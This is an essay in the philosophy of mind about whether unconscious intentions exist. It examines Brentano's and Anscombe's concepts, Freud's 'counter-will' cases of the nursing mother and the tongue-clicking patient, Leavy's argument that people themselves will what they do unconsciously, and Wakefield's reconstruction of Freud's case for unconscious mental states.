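# Unconscious Intentions and the Attribution of Goals

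## What "intentional", "unconscious" and "self-access" mean

A person has an unconscious intention when they are set on doing something and this guides their conduct without their knowing it. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for more than a century over whether unconscious intentions exist. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, held that most of mental life happens outside awareness. William James had already set out ten arguments against unconscious mental states in 1890, and warned that believing in them would turn psychology into a "tumbling-ground for whimsies". In *A New Look at Unconscious Processes* (2013), the psychoanalytic theorist Morris Eagle traces the dispute from Freud and James to the present.

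In an invented case, a man agrees every spring to visit his brother, but each time he writes down the wrong weekend or misses the train. He sincerely says that he wants to go. His wife thinks that he is unconsciously avoiding his brother. She may be right, or she may be reading a pattern into bad luck and a badly kept diary. They will struggle to settle this while "wants", "avoiding" and "unconsciously" each cover several different things. A similar problem arises when people argue about the goals of an animal, a company or a language model.

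### Two senses of "intentional"

In ordinary English, to do something intentionally is to do it on purpose. Philosophers also call a mental state intentional if it is about something, as a belief might be about rain. This use goes back to the Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1874 that every mental phenomenon has an object, such as the thing judged or hated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* connects the word with the Latin *tendere* and the image of a mind aiming at things as an archer aims at targets. The object of a mental state need not exist. People can admire Sherlock Holmes even though he is fictional, whereas kissing someone requires that person to exist.

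Readers confused the two senses during Brentano's lifetime. *From Transcendent Existence, Intentional Existence to Real Existence* (Hao, 2018) quotes a 1911 note in which Brentano complained that some people thought "intentional" had to do with "the pursuit of a goal". He conceded that he might have done better to avoid the term, but he thought modern readers would misunderstand the medieval alternative, "objective", even more badly.

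A passenger who is afraid that the plane will crash has a mental state about a crash, so the fear is intentional in Brentano's sense. But the passenger does not intend to crash the plane, and need not intend to do anything. John Searle (1983), in *The nature of Intentional states*, observes that a fear must be a fear of something or that something will occur, while an intention must be an intention to do something. Intentions are therefore only one of many kinds of mental state that are about something. Unlike Brentano, Searle thinks that some mental states, such as undirected anxiety and certain kinds of elation, are about nothing.

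Within the everyday sense, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes an intention for the future (to finish an essay by the end of the month), the intention with which someone acts (typing in order to write the first sentence) and intentional action (typing on purpose). Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, began her account of intentional action with a test. An action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, where "Why?" asks for the agent's reason and not for evidence or a mere cause. She adds that the question does not apply if the agent answers "I was not aware I was doing that", in a passage reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*.

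She also points out that one action has many descriptions, and that the agent may know of it under only some of them. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's plank, even though sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action. In the case of the man and his brother, nobody denies that the man intentionally wrote a date in his diary, but he and his wife disagree about whether he did it intentionally under the description "keeping away from my brother".

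Some philosophers think a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it, even when they know what they are doing. Suppose that a man whose job is to pump water into a house learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping for the wage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons the household intentionally without intending to. Anscombe judged such a case differently, because the reply that he was only doing his job is not among the answers by which she defines intentional action. So showing that someone knowingly brought about a result does not establish that they intended it, and showing that they brought it about unknowingly establishes even less.

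### Motive, intention, goal and function

A motive is a desire, fear or other state that moves someone to act, whether or not they have settled on acting. An intention is a state of being set on doing something, which guides conduct towards doing it. The criminal law distinguishes the two, as Güver (2024) illustrates in *The Unity of Motive* with *Inglis*, in which a mother gave her comatose son a lethal dose of heroin. The court convicted her of murder because she intended to kill him. It held that her motive, to end what she took to be his suffering, made no difference to the verdict.

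A person can also have a motive without ever forming the intention to act on it. In an example Güver takes from an older legal writer, the wife of a rich and disabled man has a motive to kill him but never intends to. A person on a diet can want to eat a burger and also want not to, but cannot intend both, because an intention is a decision about what to do. A desire does not become an intention by being stronger than the rest, because even a strong desire does not commit the person to acting as an intention does.

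Philosophers disagree about what a motive is. Anscombe counted revenge as a motive that looks back to a harm already done, and friendship as one that puts the act in a certain light, and she denied that motives are causes. Güver identifies a person's motive with a desire that both causes the action and makes sense of it. This is the outermost desire actually at work, the one whose satisfaction would complete what the person is doing. He suggests that an unconscious motive is the desire the person would naturally cite on full reflection, which would make even an unconscious motive something the person could in principle state.

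Having a goal requires less than having an intention. A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour works to bring about, so that the behaviour changes when the means to the outcome change. A rat that finds a new way to the food when someone blocks its usual passage has the food as a goal, whatever else is going on in the rat. An intention, however, can exist before there is any behaviour to observe, as when someone intends to review a book they haven't opened yet.

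A thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there, either because a designer put it there to have that effect or because natural selection preserved it for having that effect. A doorstop has the function of holding a door open but has no goal, because it does nothing to return to its place if someone kicks it aside. A thing can also pursue a goal that conflicts with its function, as a guard dog does when it leaves the yard to look for food in the neighbour's bins.

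The wife could therefore be making any of four claims. She may mean that her husband dreads the visit and the dread moves him to act as he does (a motive), or that he is set on staying away (an intention). She may mean that his muddles change with the circumstances so that he always ends up at home, and that if the brothers arranged a telephone call instead, he would lose the number (a goal). Or she may mean that the muddles persist because they spare him a quarrel (a function). Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the others, and a single missed train is compatible with all four being true or all four being false.

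### Four things "unconscious" can mean

Most of a person's beliefs are unconscious in the uncontroversial sense that the person is not currently attending to them. Someone reading a novel still believes that their street runs downhill, and will say so if asked. Baumgartner and Klawitter explain in *Intentionality of perception* that Searle includes such beliefs among the states that are about something, so he does not equate being about something with being conscious.

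Other states are inaccessible, which means that, for whatever reason, the person cannot bring them to mind when asked or by trying. Eagle reports that many psychoanalysts are now concerned with expectations about other people that a child forms without words, through repeated dealings with its parents. These expectations shape later relationships, but the adult may be unable to state them. The person was never aware of them in a form that could be put into words, so they were not pushed out of awareness.

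Repression is one explanation of why a person cannot access a mental state. On Freud's account, a motivated process keeps the state out of consciousness, typically because awareness of it would bring guilt, shame or fear. The dynamic unconscious consists of the states kept out in this way. Repression, unlike inaccessibility alone, implies that the state should become easier to access if the motive for keeping it out weakened.

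Thoughts described as unconscious do not always fit the label. Freud told an early patient, Lucy R., that she was in love with her employer. She agreed, and when he asked why she had not told him, she said she had not known, or rather had not wanted to know, and had tried to drive it out of her head. Eagle doubts that this supposed example of repression involves anything deeply buried. He thinks she more likely had the thought consciously, if briefly, and then pushed it away. The philosopher Herbert Fingarette described this kind of conduct as failing to spell out what one is doing and following a policy of not spelling it out.

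Finally, "unconscious" can mean subpersonal. A subpersonal process goes on in part of a system and helps explain what the whole system does, but it is not something the whole system thinks or wants. The brain's regulation of breathing during sleep is an example. A physiologist can learn all about it without coming to experience it as a thought of her own. Subpersonal processes are also inaccessible, but not because of repression.

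These distinctions matter to the old debate over unconscious mental states, because a person can accept some kinds and reject others. James accepted that something goes on when people act without knowing why, but he attributed it either to brief conscious states they had since forgotten or to brain processes that did not deserve to be called mental. He rejected the idea of a state that was fully mental and never conscious.

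### The parts of self-access

Self-access is a system's ability to detect, report or reason from its own states without inferring them from its behaviour as an observer would. Anscombe's example of knowledge without observation illustrates this. People usually know the position of their limbs without relying on a separate sign, such as a tingle in the knee (Speaks, 2004, *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*). Speaks contrasts this with a physical therapy patient who watches in a mirror while a machine moves her arm in circles. She knows that her arm is moving by seeing it, as anyone else in the room does.

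Self-access covers several abilities. A person may feel a state, report it, reason from it (use it as a premise in deciding what to do) or avow it. To avow an attitude is to express it directly in a first-person statement. "I'm furious with you" is normally an avowal. In "I must be furious with him, since I keep slamming doors", the speaker infers the same anger from evidence. When self-access fails, a person can still know of the state, but only by this kind of inference.

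Clinicians describe patients who have some of these abilities without others. In *The Relationship between Consciousness and Unconscious Processes*, a draft paper on psychoanalytic evidence, Kirshner cites work on people with anger disorders who seem to feel anger without recognising it in a way that would let them reason about it. He also discusses a proposal by Feyaerts and Vanheule that a person may know of a wish "in a third person sense", as one knows of somebody else's motives. For example, an analyst might persuade a patient that he wants to fail his examination. The patient might then repeat this as a fact about himself, but still be unable to say "I want to fail" as an expression of what he wants.

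This evidence is limited because it comes largely from what patients say in treatment, and Kirshner stresses that what they manage to say depends a good deal on how the analyst responds. A patient who eventually reports a wish may have discovered it or adopted it from the analyst. But the distinction between reporting and avowing does not depend on clinical evidence, since anyone who has accepted a friend's unwelcome account of their own behaviour has some experience of it.

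The table applies these distinctions to five cases. In the last, a driver who has moved house takes the old route home while thinking about something else.

| Case | Is it about something? | Motive, intention, goal or function | Sense of "unconscious" | Self-access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat | Disputed | Function; a goal only in a thin sense, since it has one means | None: there is no awareness for anything to be outside | None |
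| Early visual processing of edges | Disputed | Function | Subpersonal | None; people know of it by inference, from experiments |
| A belief one is not thinking about | Yes | None of these, though it can guide an intention | Not now attended to | Can report it, reason from it and avow it |
| A repressed wish | Yes, on Freud's account | Motive; disputed whether it can be an intention | Repressed, and so not accessible | Perhaps felt; otherwise known by inference; not avowed |
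| Driving home on the old route | Disputed for the habit; the intention to go home is about something | A habit, perhaps with the old house as its goal, against an intention to go to the new one | Not now attended to | Can avow the intention; finds out about the route by looking |

The thermostat keeps signalling for heat in a cold room even when the boiler has broken down, so it barely counts as having a goal. The driver, by contrast, may go round a closed road and still arrive at the old house. Her behaviour has then adapted to a change in the available means, against her own intention. In this respect she resembles the patients in whom Freud saw a "counter-will", an idea that takes control of behaviour in opposition to what the person consciously intends. Yet she has nothing to hide from herself, and she will laugh about it when she notices the street. Behaviour that works against a sincere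 intention is therefore not enough to show repression.

### Four questions

The subject divides into four questions, and answering one leaves most of the others open. The first is whether a state can be about something when its bearer has no access to it. If it cannot, there are no hidden intentions, since every intention is about something. The second is whether such a state can be an intention, which involves a commitment to acting, or only a wish or a fear. The third is whose intention it is. If a man keeps missing his train, the intention might belong to him or to some part of him, or there might be only a mechanism in his brain that intends nothing. The fourth is how anyone could tell which of these is true, since we usually find out what people intend by asking them.

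## Freud's counter-will and Leavy's unconscious subject

Freud introduced the counter-will in *A case of successful treatment by hypnotism*, a paper about a woman who was determined to breast-feed her babies but could not. He published it in two parts, in December 1892 and January 1893, and the English title comes from James Strachey's 1950 translation. The paper discusses hysteria, the diagnosis doctors then gave to patients with paralyses, pains, vomiting and other bodily symptoms for which they could find no physical cause. Nearly a century later, the American psychoanalyst Stanley Leavy used the same term in *In the Image of God* (1988) to argue that people themselves will whatever they do unconsciously.

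### The mother who could not feed her child

Freud had known the patient since her childhood. She was in her twenties, happily married, capable and calm, and not even her family doctor thought her neurotic. When she had her first child she meant to breast-feed, but she produced little milk, feeding hurt, she lost her appetite and she lay awake at night. After about two weeks the family gave up and hired a wet nurse, and all these problems went away, though Freud saw none of this himself.

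Things went worse with her second child, three years later. She vomited everything she ate, became agitated when anyone brought food to her bed and could not sleep at all. Her two doctors, one of them Freud's older colleague Josef Breuer, advised one last attempt with the help of hypnosis, and they brought Freud in on the evening of the fourth day. She was not pleased to see him. He found her flushed and furious with herself, fighting with all her strength against an inability that grew with each attempt. She had eaten nothing all day to avoid vomiting.

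Freud hypnotised her in three minutes by having her fix her gaze, and then he contradicted her fears. He told her that she would look after the baby very well, that her stomach was calm, and that she was already looking forward to her next meal. She woke with no memory of this, ate, slept, and fed the baby without difficulty the next morning. But when a large midday meal arrived, she began vomiting before she had touched it, and by evening she was as bad as before. In the second session Freud told her that five minutes after he left she would turn on her family and demand to know where her dinner was and how she was supposed to feed a child if they starved her. She did exactly that, and her husband found her harshness towards her mother very odd. The following evening she refused further treatment because nothing was wrong with her any more, and she went on to feed the child for eight months.

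The same symptoms returned a year later, after the birth of a third child, and two sessions of hypnosis again ended them. The couple had been cool towards Freud, who was rather annoyed that nobody ever mentioned his success, and they explained why only after this treatment. The mother said she had been ashamed that hypnosis could do what all her willpower could not.

Freud regarded the comparison between the births as a kind of control. Two weeks of trying without hypnosis had failed with the first child, and a couple of days with it had succeeded with the other two. Milk often comes in around the fourth day anyway, so three births in one woman cannot rule out that she would have recovered without treatment, but the comparison makes it less likely. The result also suggests that her thoughts about feeding affected whether she could feed, since Freud had tried to change only her thoughts. It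 shows little about what kind of thoughts they were, because she might have recovered this way whether Freud had calmed her fear or overcome a hidden will.

### How a contrary idea takes over the body

Freud admitted that he had no direct information about what had gone on in this patient and had to infer it. He assumed that everyone's intentions are ideas of doing something, accompanied by a feeling of expectation. In his view, the strength of this feeling depends on how much the outcome matters to the person and how uncertain it is. The uncertainty takes the form of contrary thoughts, which Freud called "distressing antithetic ideas". For an intention, these are roughly that I won't manage it, that it is too hard for me, and that other people have failed at it too.

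Healthy people are confident enough to suppress such thoughts and hardly notice having them. People with neuroses are less confident and give these thoughts more attention. The effect depends on the neurosis. In neurasthenia, a diagnosis of the time for nervous exhaustion, the intention and the antithetic idea are both conscious. The idea weakens the intention, and patients are aware that their will is weak.

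In hysteria the antithetic idea loses its connection with the intention and persists separately, often without the patient's knowledge. When the moment comes to act, the idea moves the body as easily as an intention normally would, and the patient is surprised to find that her will is firm but has no effect. Freud suspected that the idea's separation from the intention and its control of the body were a single process. Because the two are no longer connected in consciousness, the intention cannot inhibit the idea.

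Freud applied this to the mother by imagining her as a neurasthenic. She would have consciously dreaded the task, worried about what might go wrong, and after much wavering either fed the baby without trouble or given up out of fear. The hysterical patient may be unaware of any fear. She goes ahead without hesitation, but then behaves as if it were her will not to feed the child at all. She has the complaints a malingerer would offer as an excuse, along with physical signs in the stomach that no malingerer could produce. Freud inferred that the counter-will has more control over the body than conscious pretence does. *Litteraturbericht*, an 1894 review by Pelman, keeps Freud's German terms, describing the neurasthenic as having a weakness of the will (*Willensschwäche*) and the hysteric a perversion of it (*Willensperversion*).

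Freud still had to explain why this patient's exhaustion after giving birth let the antithetic idea prevail instead of weakening it too. He answered that the exhaustion is only partial. It affects the parts of the nervous system that underlie her ordinary conscious thoughts. The parts that underlie the suppressed ideas have been idle and are still fresh, so those ideas prevail.

### The patient who clicked her tongue

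Freud thought he had more direct evidence from another patient, a strong-willed woman. A peculiar click of the tongue kept interrupting her conversation. When he asked about it, she could say only that she had had it for a long time. Under hypnosis she told him how it began. Her younger daughter was very ill and had finally fallen asleep after a day of convulsions. Sitting by the bed, the patient told herself that she must keep absolutely quiet, and then she clicked. The clicking went away, but some years later she was driving through a forest in a thunderstorm when lightning struck a tree just ahead of the carriage. She told herself not to scream or the horses would bolt, and the click came back and stayed.

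Freud described her again in a lecture in Vienna on January 11, 1893, which appears in the collection *Study on Hysteria*. He said that her "fear that she might make a noise turned into actually making one" and called this an instance of "hysterical counter-will". In the earlier paper, he reported that the clicking stopped once she had uncovered its origin and never returned in all the years he knew her.

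The same woman appears as Emmy von N. in Breuer and Freud's *Studies on Hysteria* (1895), where Freud printed his daily notes on her treatment. One morning she told him about the sickbed. Before that visit ended, Breuer walked in unexpectedly and frightened her, and she clicked. She was still clicking the next day. That evening she told Freud about the thunderstorm, but as the origin of her stammer. One could argue in the paper's defence that the clicking persisted because she had so far told only half of its history, and Freud did think that the click and the stammer had similar causes. Even so, his notes make the cure look much less immediate than the paper did.

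Freud's best direct evidence for a counter-will is therefore a set of memories that a hypnotised patient produced when her doctor asked for them. In the same book, Breuer was more cautious about one kind of support for such memories. He believed his patient Anna O.'s account of how her symptoms began, but he did not count the symptoms' disappearance as evidence for her account, because suggestion might explain the disappearance equally well.

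If Freud described both women's contrary ideas correctly, neither idea was a wish. The mother's was that she would fail, and the other woman's was that she might make a noise. Freud also borrowed cases from the French physician Guinon, whose patients had seen someone with a tic, or a comedian pulling a face, and became afraid that they would have to imitate it, which they then did. It would be strange to say that they wanted to grimace. They are more like a learner on a bicycle who stares at the pothole she is afraid of and rides into it.

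Freud's other examples in the same paper include medieval nuns who uttered blasphemies in their deliria and well-behaved boys who became insolent and unruly in hysterical attacks. These people had plausibly been tempted to do the forbidden thing and had been holding back. Freud used the same term for both sorts of case, and by the end of the paper he wrote of inhibited *intentions* that live on in a shadow realm and emerge like evil spirits to take over the body. But the case on which he built the theory seems to involve a fear of failing, which is different from an intention to fail.

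### What became of the term

Freud kept using "counter-will" occasionally for about twenty years. M. Guy Thompson traces the term's history in *The Truth About Freud's Technique* (1994), drawing on a note by Leavy. In *The Psychopathology of Everyday Life* (1901), Freud used it to explain why people so often delay payments or make mistakes in them, and he attributed many other errors and omissions to it. People who forget to pay a bill may well prefer to keep the money, so in these cases the contrary idea is closer to a wish than to a fear. People can also forget a bill without being ill or exhausted.

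In 1912 Freud applied the term to impotence. As Thompson quotes him, the patient sometimes says he feels an obstacle inside him, a "counter-will" that thwarts his conscious intention. Unlike the breast-feeding mother, this man can feel and report that something opposes him, though he describes it as an obstacle and does not avow it as something he wants. A counter-will in this later sense therefore need not be wholly unconscious.

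After that the term seems to drop out of Freud's writing. In the note Thompson quotes, Leavy suggests that it broke up into more specific concepts: resistance (a patient's opposition to the work of the treatment), repression, unconscious conflict and finally drive. "Drive" translates *Trieb*, Freud's word for an impersonal force that pushes a person towards some satisfaction. Thompson points out that Freud hardly used the word before 1905. Leavy thought the new concepts were more precise but no longer suggested a personal will. By 1915, when Freud set out his general arguments for unconscious mental states, the language of drives was well established.

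The psychoanalyst Otto Rank and the developmental psychologist Gordon Neufeld use "counterwill" for something else, an instinctive resistance to coercion by other people.

### Leavy's argument

Leavy was a practising Freudian and a lifelong Episcopalian, and his book collects lectures in which he tried to reconcile psychoanalysis with religious faith. He believed that people act on unconscious intentions at least as much as on conscious ones. His example is a man whose natural wish to be successful may obscure another intention, to surpass the brother who outdid him in childhood as a student or an athlete, or who won undeserved praise from their parents. The man keeps this intention hidden because it would be painful or shameful to admit. The analyst gradually detects it from small things he says. He might mention the Grimm tales in which the youngest child is favoured, and later reveal that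 he fantasises about being that child and triumphing over his wicked siblings. His success gives him no satisfaction as long as this secret desire remains unfulfilled.

Leavy calls this hidden state an intention, a desire and a fantasy within a single paragraph. He describes good evidence of a motive, since jealousy would explain both the ambition and the dissatisfaction. But to intend to beat his brother, the man would have to be set on it, and the intention would have to guide his actions. The example includes no evidence of this, such as the man abandoning a promising career in law because his brother had moved into medicine.

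The example leads Leavy to a question about responsibility. If my actions are dictated by forces over which I have no control, he asks, whose actions are they? His answer begins from Freud's old word, which he thinks worth remembering whenever anyone says "the unconscious". It can be set out in steps:

1. Willing needs a subject. "Will" is a verb as well as a noun, so where there is willing, there is someone who wills.
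2. When I do something that I say I did not will, my listener has a right to ask who did will it.
3. The only candidate is me.
4. So I willed it, and the "blind, impersonal, unconscious forces" that I would like to blame "are me".

This argument leads to what Thompson calls the "unconscious subject". Leavy says it is *as if* another personality inhabited us, but the point of the argument is that each of us is only one person.

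Leavy adds that it would be equally wrong to assume that we will all our actions in the same way. He asks whether I can will what I will, even if I can do what I will. He credits the thought to Spinoza and concedes that the aspect of the "I" that enforces my willing is hard to grasp. This lets him say that the mother willed her vomiting, but not in the way she willed to feed her child. However, he does not explain what this other way of willing is. If a person can will something without knowing of it, choosing it or being able to stop it, he needs to explain what makes it willing at all.

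Leavy also disagrees with Freud, who wanted psychoanalysis to be a natural science. Leavy thinks this is why Freud replaced the counter-will with impersonal energies, which sounded more like the forces that physicists measure. He warns against concluding that psychoanalysts have discovered forces inside people that are both mental and impersonal. This warning is harder to accept because the counter-will was not a purely personal notion even in 1892, when Freud was already explaining it by the fatigue of parts of the nervous system.

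### Thompson's reading

Thompson agrees with Leavy and applies the point to symptoms. In his view, Freud's neurotic patients "unconsciously intended their symptoms and phantasies", and their unconscious did not simply cause them. Thompson thinks that when Freud wrote of a counter-will, Freud suspected there was an unconscious form of subjectivity that could intend a symptom, but lost sight of it as he looked for causes.

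Thompson bases his case for this on what symptoms and fantasies mean. Freud at first believed that hysteria came from actual seductions in childhood. When he concluded that some of the scenes his patients described had never happened, he decided that the fantasies mattered almost as much as real events would have. Thompson takes them to be disguised messages conveying truths that patients in some sense knew but could not bring themselves to admit. He adds that Freud lacked a concept of "intentionality", which would have explained how patients conveyed these truths.

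A fantasy about the patient's father is intentional in Brentano's sense, but it does not follow that the patient produced it on purpose. Thompson argues from the claim that symptoms have meaning to the claim that patients intend them, and the concept of intentionality alone does not support that inference. Calling a symptom a message is a stronger claim, because people normally send messages on purpose, but it requires evidence that the symptom is a message and not merely a sign. A blush, for example, is a sign of embarrassment, but hardly anyone blushes in order to tell other people that they are embarrassed.

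Thompson's contrast between intending and causing is also less sharp than it looks, because he says only that the symptoms were not *simply* caused. They could be both caused and intended. On Güver's account of motives, for example, the desire that makes sense of an action is also among its causes. If the same is true of symptoms, finding a symptom's cause would not show that the patient did not intend it, which helps Thompson respond to Freud's mechanical explanations.

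### Does "will" prove that someone wills?

Leavy's first premise draws on grammar, which gives it little support. "The car won't start" contains the verb "will" and has a subject, but nobody concludes that the car has a will. In German, *Gegenwille* is only a noun, and the patient is not the subject of the sentence in which Freud introduced it. As Pelman reports that sentence, the antithetic idea establishes itself *sozusagen*, "so to speak", as a counter-will. If the grammatical subject were always the one willing, it would be the idea that wills. Grammar can show that anyone who says a thing was willed needs to say who or what willed it, but not that they were right to say it was willed.

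A better version of the premise, which does not depend on words, is that every intention belongs to someone. Most people would grant this, but it implies only that if there was an intention to keep the baby from feeding, someone had it.

The argument therefore depends entirely on the second premise, which contains a hidden assumption. A listener may ask "Who, then, did want to?", but the question assumes that somebody did. If a man slips on the ice, a bystander may ask who wanted him to fall, and the correct answer is that nobody did. Anscombe's question "Why?" can fail in a similar way, when the agent did not know that he was doing the thing in question. Leavy's conclusion requires the question to have an answer in the cases he cares about, which is the point in dispute. An analyst might have good evidence in a particular case that the patient did want to, but then the evidence would establish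 the point and the argument from "will" would add nothing to it.

The evidence in the mother's case does not favour Leavy. Freud says that she behaved *as if* it were her will not to feed the child, which describes how her behaviour looked. He is equally careful in his 1893 lecture, where he describes a woman with piercing pains between her eyebrows whose grandmother had once given her a "piercing" look. He comments that it is "as though there were an intention" to express a mental state through a physical one. His explanation by partial exhaustion also does not require a will, because an idea will get through if the parts of the nervous system that normally hold it back are tired.

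The course of the treatment supports the same conclusion. The mother's symptoms stopped when the wet nurse took over, which one would expect whether she had been set on not feeding and had got what she wanted, or had been afraid of feeding and no longer had to do it. The two explanations differ over what should happen if the symptoms are removed while she still has the baby to feed. A person who is set on an outcome and loses one means to it tends to find another. But after the second session the mother's vomiting and pains were gone, and nothing took their place for eight months. The simplest reading is that she stopped being afraid after Freud told her that she need not be, though his suggestions may also have changed her hidden intention.

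### What Leavy and Thompson could answer

They have a good reply to the point about exhaustion, which is that a mechanical explanation of an event does not exclude a personal one. When a man raises his arm to vote, a physiologist can explain the movement by nerves and muscles, but the man is still voting. Fatigue might likewise explain *when* the mother's contrary idea prevailed without settling what sort of thing it was.

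Fatigue also fails to explain why the trouble took the form it did. Exhaustion should make a person do everything a little worse, but Freud's patients failed at the thing they most wanted to do, when they wanted to do it. He thought this gave hysteria its "demonic" character. The woman who clicked made a noise when she had resolved to be silent, rather than making some unrelated mistake, and Freud can explain this only by referring to the content of her idea. Weakened control alone would let through any idea, whatever its content. If a process depends on an idea's content in this way, there is a case for calling it mental, and if it is mental, it is reasonable to ask whose mind it belongs to.

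What patients say after they recover offers some further support. According to Breuer, once a divided patient's two states have merged again, she looks back and sees herself as a single person who was aware of all the nonsense throughout. She believes she could have prevented it if she had wanted to, and feels as though she had done all the mischief deliberately. Anna O. went through a period of this, and told him that even at her worst a calm observer had sat in a corner of her brain and watched. The patient herself seems to reach something very like Leavy's conclusion once her self-access has returned.

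Anna O. accused herself of having simulated her whole illness, but Breuer did not take this at face value. She said it during a temporary depression, along with a number of childish self-reproaches, and he thought that the clear thinking she remembered must often have been completely absent. A person can also watch herself do something without doing it on purpose. People who have been through something shameful or frightening often feel afterwards, sometimes wrongly, that they could have stopped it.

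The reply therefore succeeds against the view that the counter-will was only nervous exhaustion, but it supports only the existence of a state that had a content and influenced what these women did without their recognising it. That state could have been a fear. The reply does not require the mother to have decided to deprive her child of milk, and the content Freud gave to her contrary idea counts against such a decision. Leavy's argument is stronger in the cases of his jealous brother and the unpaid bills of 1901, where the person has something to gain and a motive for not noticing.

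One could also read Leavy as giving his patients advice instead of proving something about them. Psychoanalysis, he writes, tries to reveal the other will and "to be brave enough to acknowledge it as our own". A person can take responsibility for what she did without having intended it, as people do when they apologise for a careless remark. But the patient still needs to know what she is acknowledging. If Freud was right about the mother, the honest admission would have been "I am afraid that I can't feed this child", and nothing he reports about her shows that "I don't want to feed this child" would have been true.

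## Whether a state can be about something when its bearer is unaware of it

Freud attributed a mother's inability to feed her child to an idea of failing that she did not know she had. Many philosophers of his day would have said that no such idea could exist, because they took "mental" to mean "conscious". In their view, a physical condition of her nerves might have upset her stomach, but that condition was not about failing.

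### Freud's arguments of 1915

Freud gave his main reply in his 1915 essay *Das Unbewusste* ("The Unconscious", reissued by Reclam in 2016). He argued that conscious life is full of gaps. People make slips of the tongue, have dreams and develop symptoms that nothing in their conscious thoughts explains. Even on an ordinary day, we have ideas without knowing where they came from and reach conclusions without knowing how. Suppose a woman gives up on a crossword clue at breakfast and the answer comes to her on the bus. If she went on thinking about the clue unconsciously, that would explain an answer that otherwise seems to come from nowhere.

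Freud held that a gain in sense and coherence is a good enough reason to go beyond what we directly experience. He added that if doctors can influence conscious processes by assuming there is an unconscious, their success is unassailable proof that it exists. This second claim is too strong, since a treatment can work for reasons other than those its inventor had in mind.

Freud also used memory as evidence for unconscious mental states. A person is conscious of very little at any moment, so most of what they know must be unconscious most of the time. Opponents could answer that a memory nobody is thinking of is only a physical trace, from which a mental state may arise again. Freud thought this answer either assumed that everything mental is conscious, which was the point in dispute, or merely defined "mental" that way. A definition cannot be refuted, but he thought this one was inconvenient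 because it cut mental life into disconnected pieces and forced psychologists to stop work when they still had something to explain.

Freud admitted that the argument about latent memories was in danger of becoming a quarrel about words, so he turned to what people knew about these states. Nobody could say anything useful about their chemistry or physiology. But anyone could describe them in the terms used for conscious states, as ideas, strivings or decisions, and could make them conscious with some effort. Physiologists have learned a great deal about memory since 1915, which weakens his first point, but his second has held up better. A scientist who finds the trace of my sister's telephone number in my brain still has to mention the number to say what it is a trace of.

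Freud also argued from how we understand other people. We are directly aware only of our own mental states, and we infer that others have minds because this makes sense of their behavior. People once extended the same inference to animals, plants and stones, and it became less reliable the less the thing resembled them. Freud wrote that psychoanalysis requires only that people also apply the inference to themselves. If I do something that I cannot connect with the rest of my mental life, I should treat it as if somebody else had done it and ask what that person must have been thinking. He remarked that people are good at interpreting in others the same acts whose mental significance they deny in themselves.

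Freud saw that this inference, taken strictly, leads to a second consciousness inside me, not to an unconscious. He rejected the second consciousness for three reasons. First, a consciousness that its own bearer knows nothing about hardly deserves discussion, and nobody who objected to unconscious mental states would be happier with an "unconscious consciousness". Second, the hidden processes seem to be unaware of each other, so there would have to be a third consciousness, a fourth, and perhaps infinitely many. Third, some of these processes have features that seem alien to us and contradict what we know of consciousness. He therefore concluded instead that the inference shows there are mental acts without consciousness.

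This change needs more defence than Freud gave it. When I infer that a crying child is in pain, I ascribe to the child a state like the one I am in when I cry, and that state is conscious. If Freud removes the consciousness, he has to say what is left and why it is still mental. His three reasons do not help, because a critic could accept all of them and still conclude that a mere brain process caused the slip or the symptom.

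### Wakefield's Freud

According to the philosopher and psychiatric theorist Jerome Wakefield, Freud had an account of what is left of a mental state without consciousness. In *Freud and Philosophy of Mind, Volume 1* (2018), Wakefield pieces this account together from remarks scattered through Freud's writings and traces it to Brentano, who taught Freud philosophy at university.

Wakefield first sets repression aside. *“Unconscious” as “Mental and Not Conscious”*, a chapter of the same book, explains why Freud's case for unconscious mental states could not rest on his patients, as most commentators have assumed it does. We can't tell what became of a thought just from the fact that someone pushed it out of consciousness. It might have ceased to exist, or left behind a physical disposition to think it again. The philosopher James Mill suggested that people can ignore something, such as the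 tension in their muscles, until they can no longer notice it, and he seems to have regarded what they ignored as still mental. His son John Stuart Mill agreed that this happens but thought that only a physiological disposition remained.

Freud's most careful arguments use examples that involve no illness and need not involve repression. These include solving a problem without being aware of working on it, carrying out a hypnotist's instruction after waking, and the slip of a parliamentary speaker who declared a session closed when he meant to open it.

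But examples alone cannot settle the matter if "mental" means "conscious". On Wakefield's reading, Freud replies that the word works like the name of a natural substance. People first picked out gold by its yellow colour, and chemists later discovered what makes something gold. The tiny gold particles in ruby glass are still gold, though they are red. In the same way, we start from conscious states as our samples of the mental, and "mental" applies to whatever shares their underlying nature, which may include states that are not conscious. On this account, Freud could speak of unconscious thoughts without changing the word's meaning, because he was making a claim about what the samples have in common.

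In Wakefield's reconstruction, conscious and unconscious mental states both represent things. Freud accepted Brentano's idea that aboutness is the mark of the mental, but dropped his view that everything with this mark is conscious. Eagle sets out an earlier version of the argument, which Wakefield published in 1992. Its premises are that the essence of the mental is representation rather than consciousness, and that brain states can represent things. Its conclusion is that a brain state can be mental without being conscious.

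The argument is valid only if the middle step means that brain states can represent things *without being conscious*. An opponent will grant only that conscious brain states represent things. Wakefield acknowledges that Freud never explained how an unconscious brain state gets its content, and that philosophers still have not agreed on an answer. Someone could also dispute the first step, because conscious states share awareness as well as aboutness. If Searle is right that some anxiety is about nothing, then some conscious states have awareness without aboutness.

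The reconstruction therefore defeats the objection that unconscious thoughts are a contradiction in terms, but leaves open whether any exist. Wakefield continues the inquiry in *Freud and Philosophy of Mind, Volume 2*, which traces the dispute from Descartes and Leibniz to Freud and James and adds a new argument about the importance of dreams.

### Brentano's and James's replies

Brentano knew several arguments for unconscious mental acts and rejected them all. One was that without them there would be an infinite regress. If every mental act is conscious, then someone who hears a note must be aware of hearing it, aware of that awareness, and so on forever, unless they are unaware of some act in the series. Brentano answered that the hearing includes an awareness of itself. The note is its primary object and the hearing is its own secondary object, so no further act is needed.

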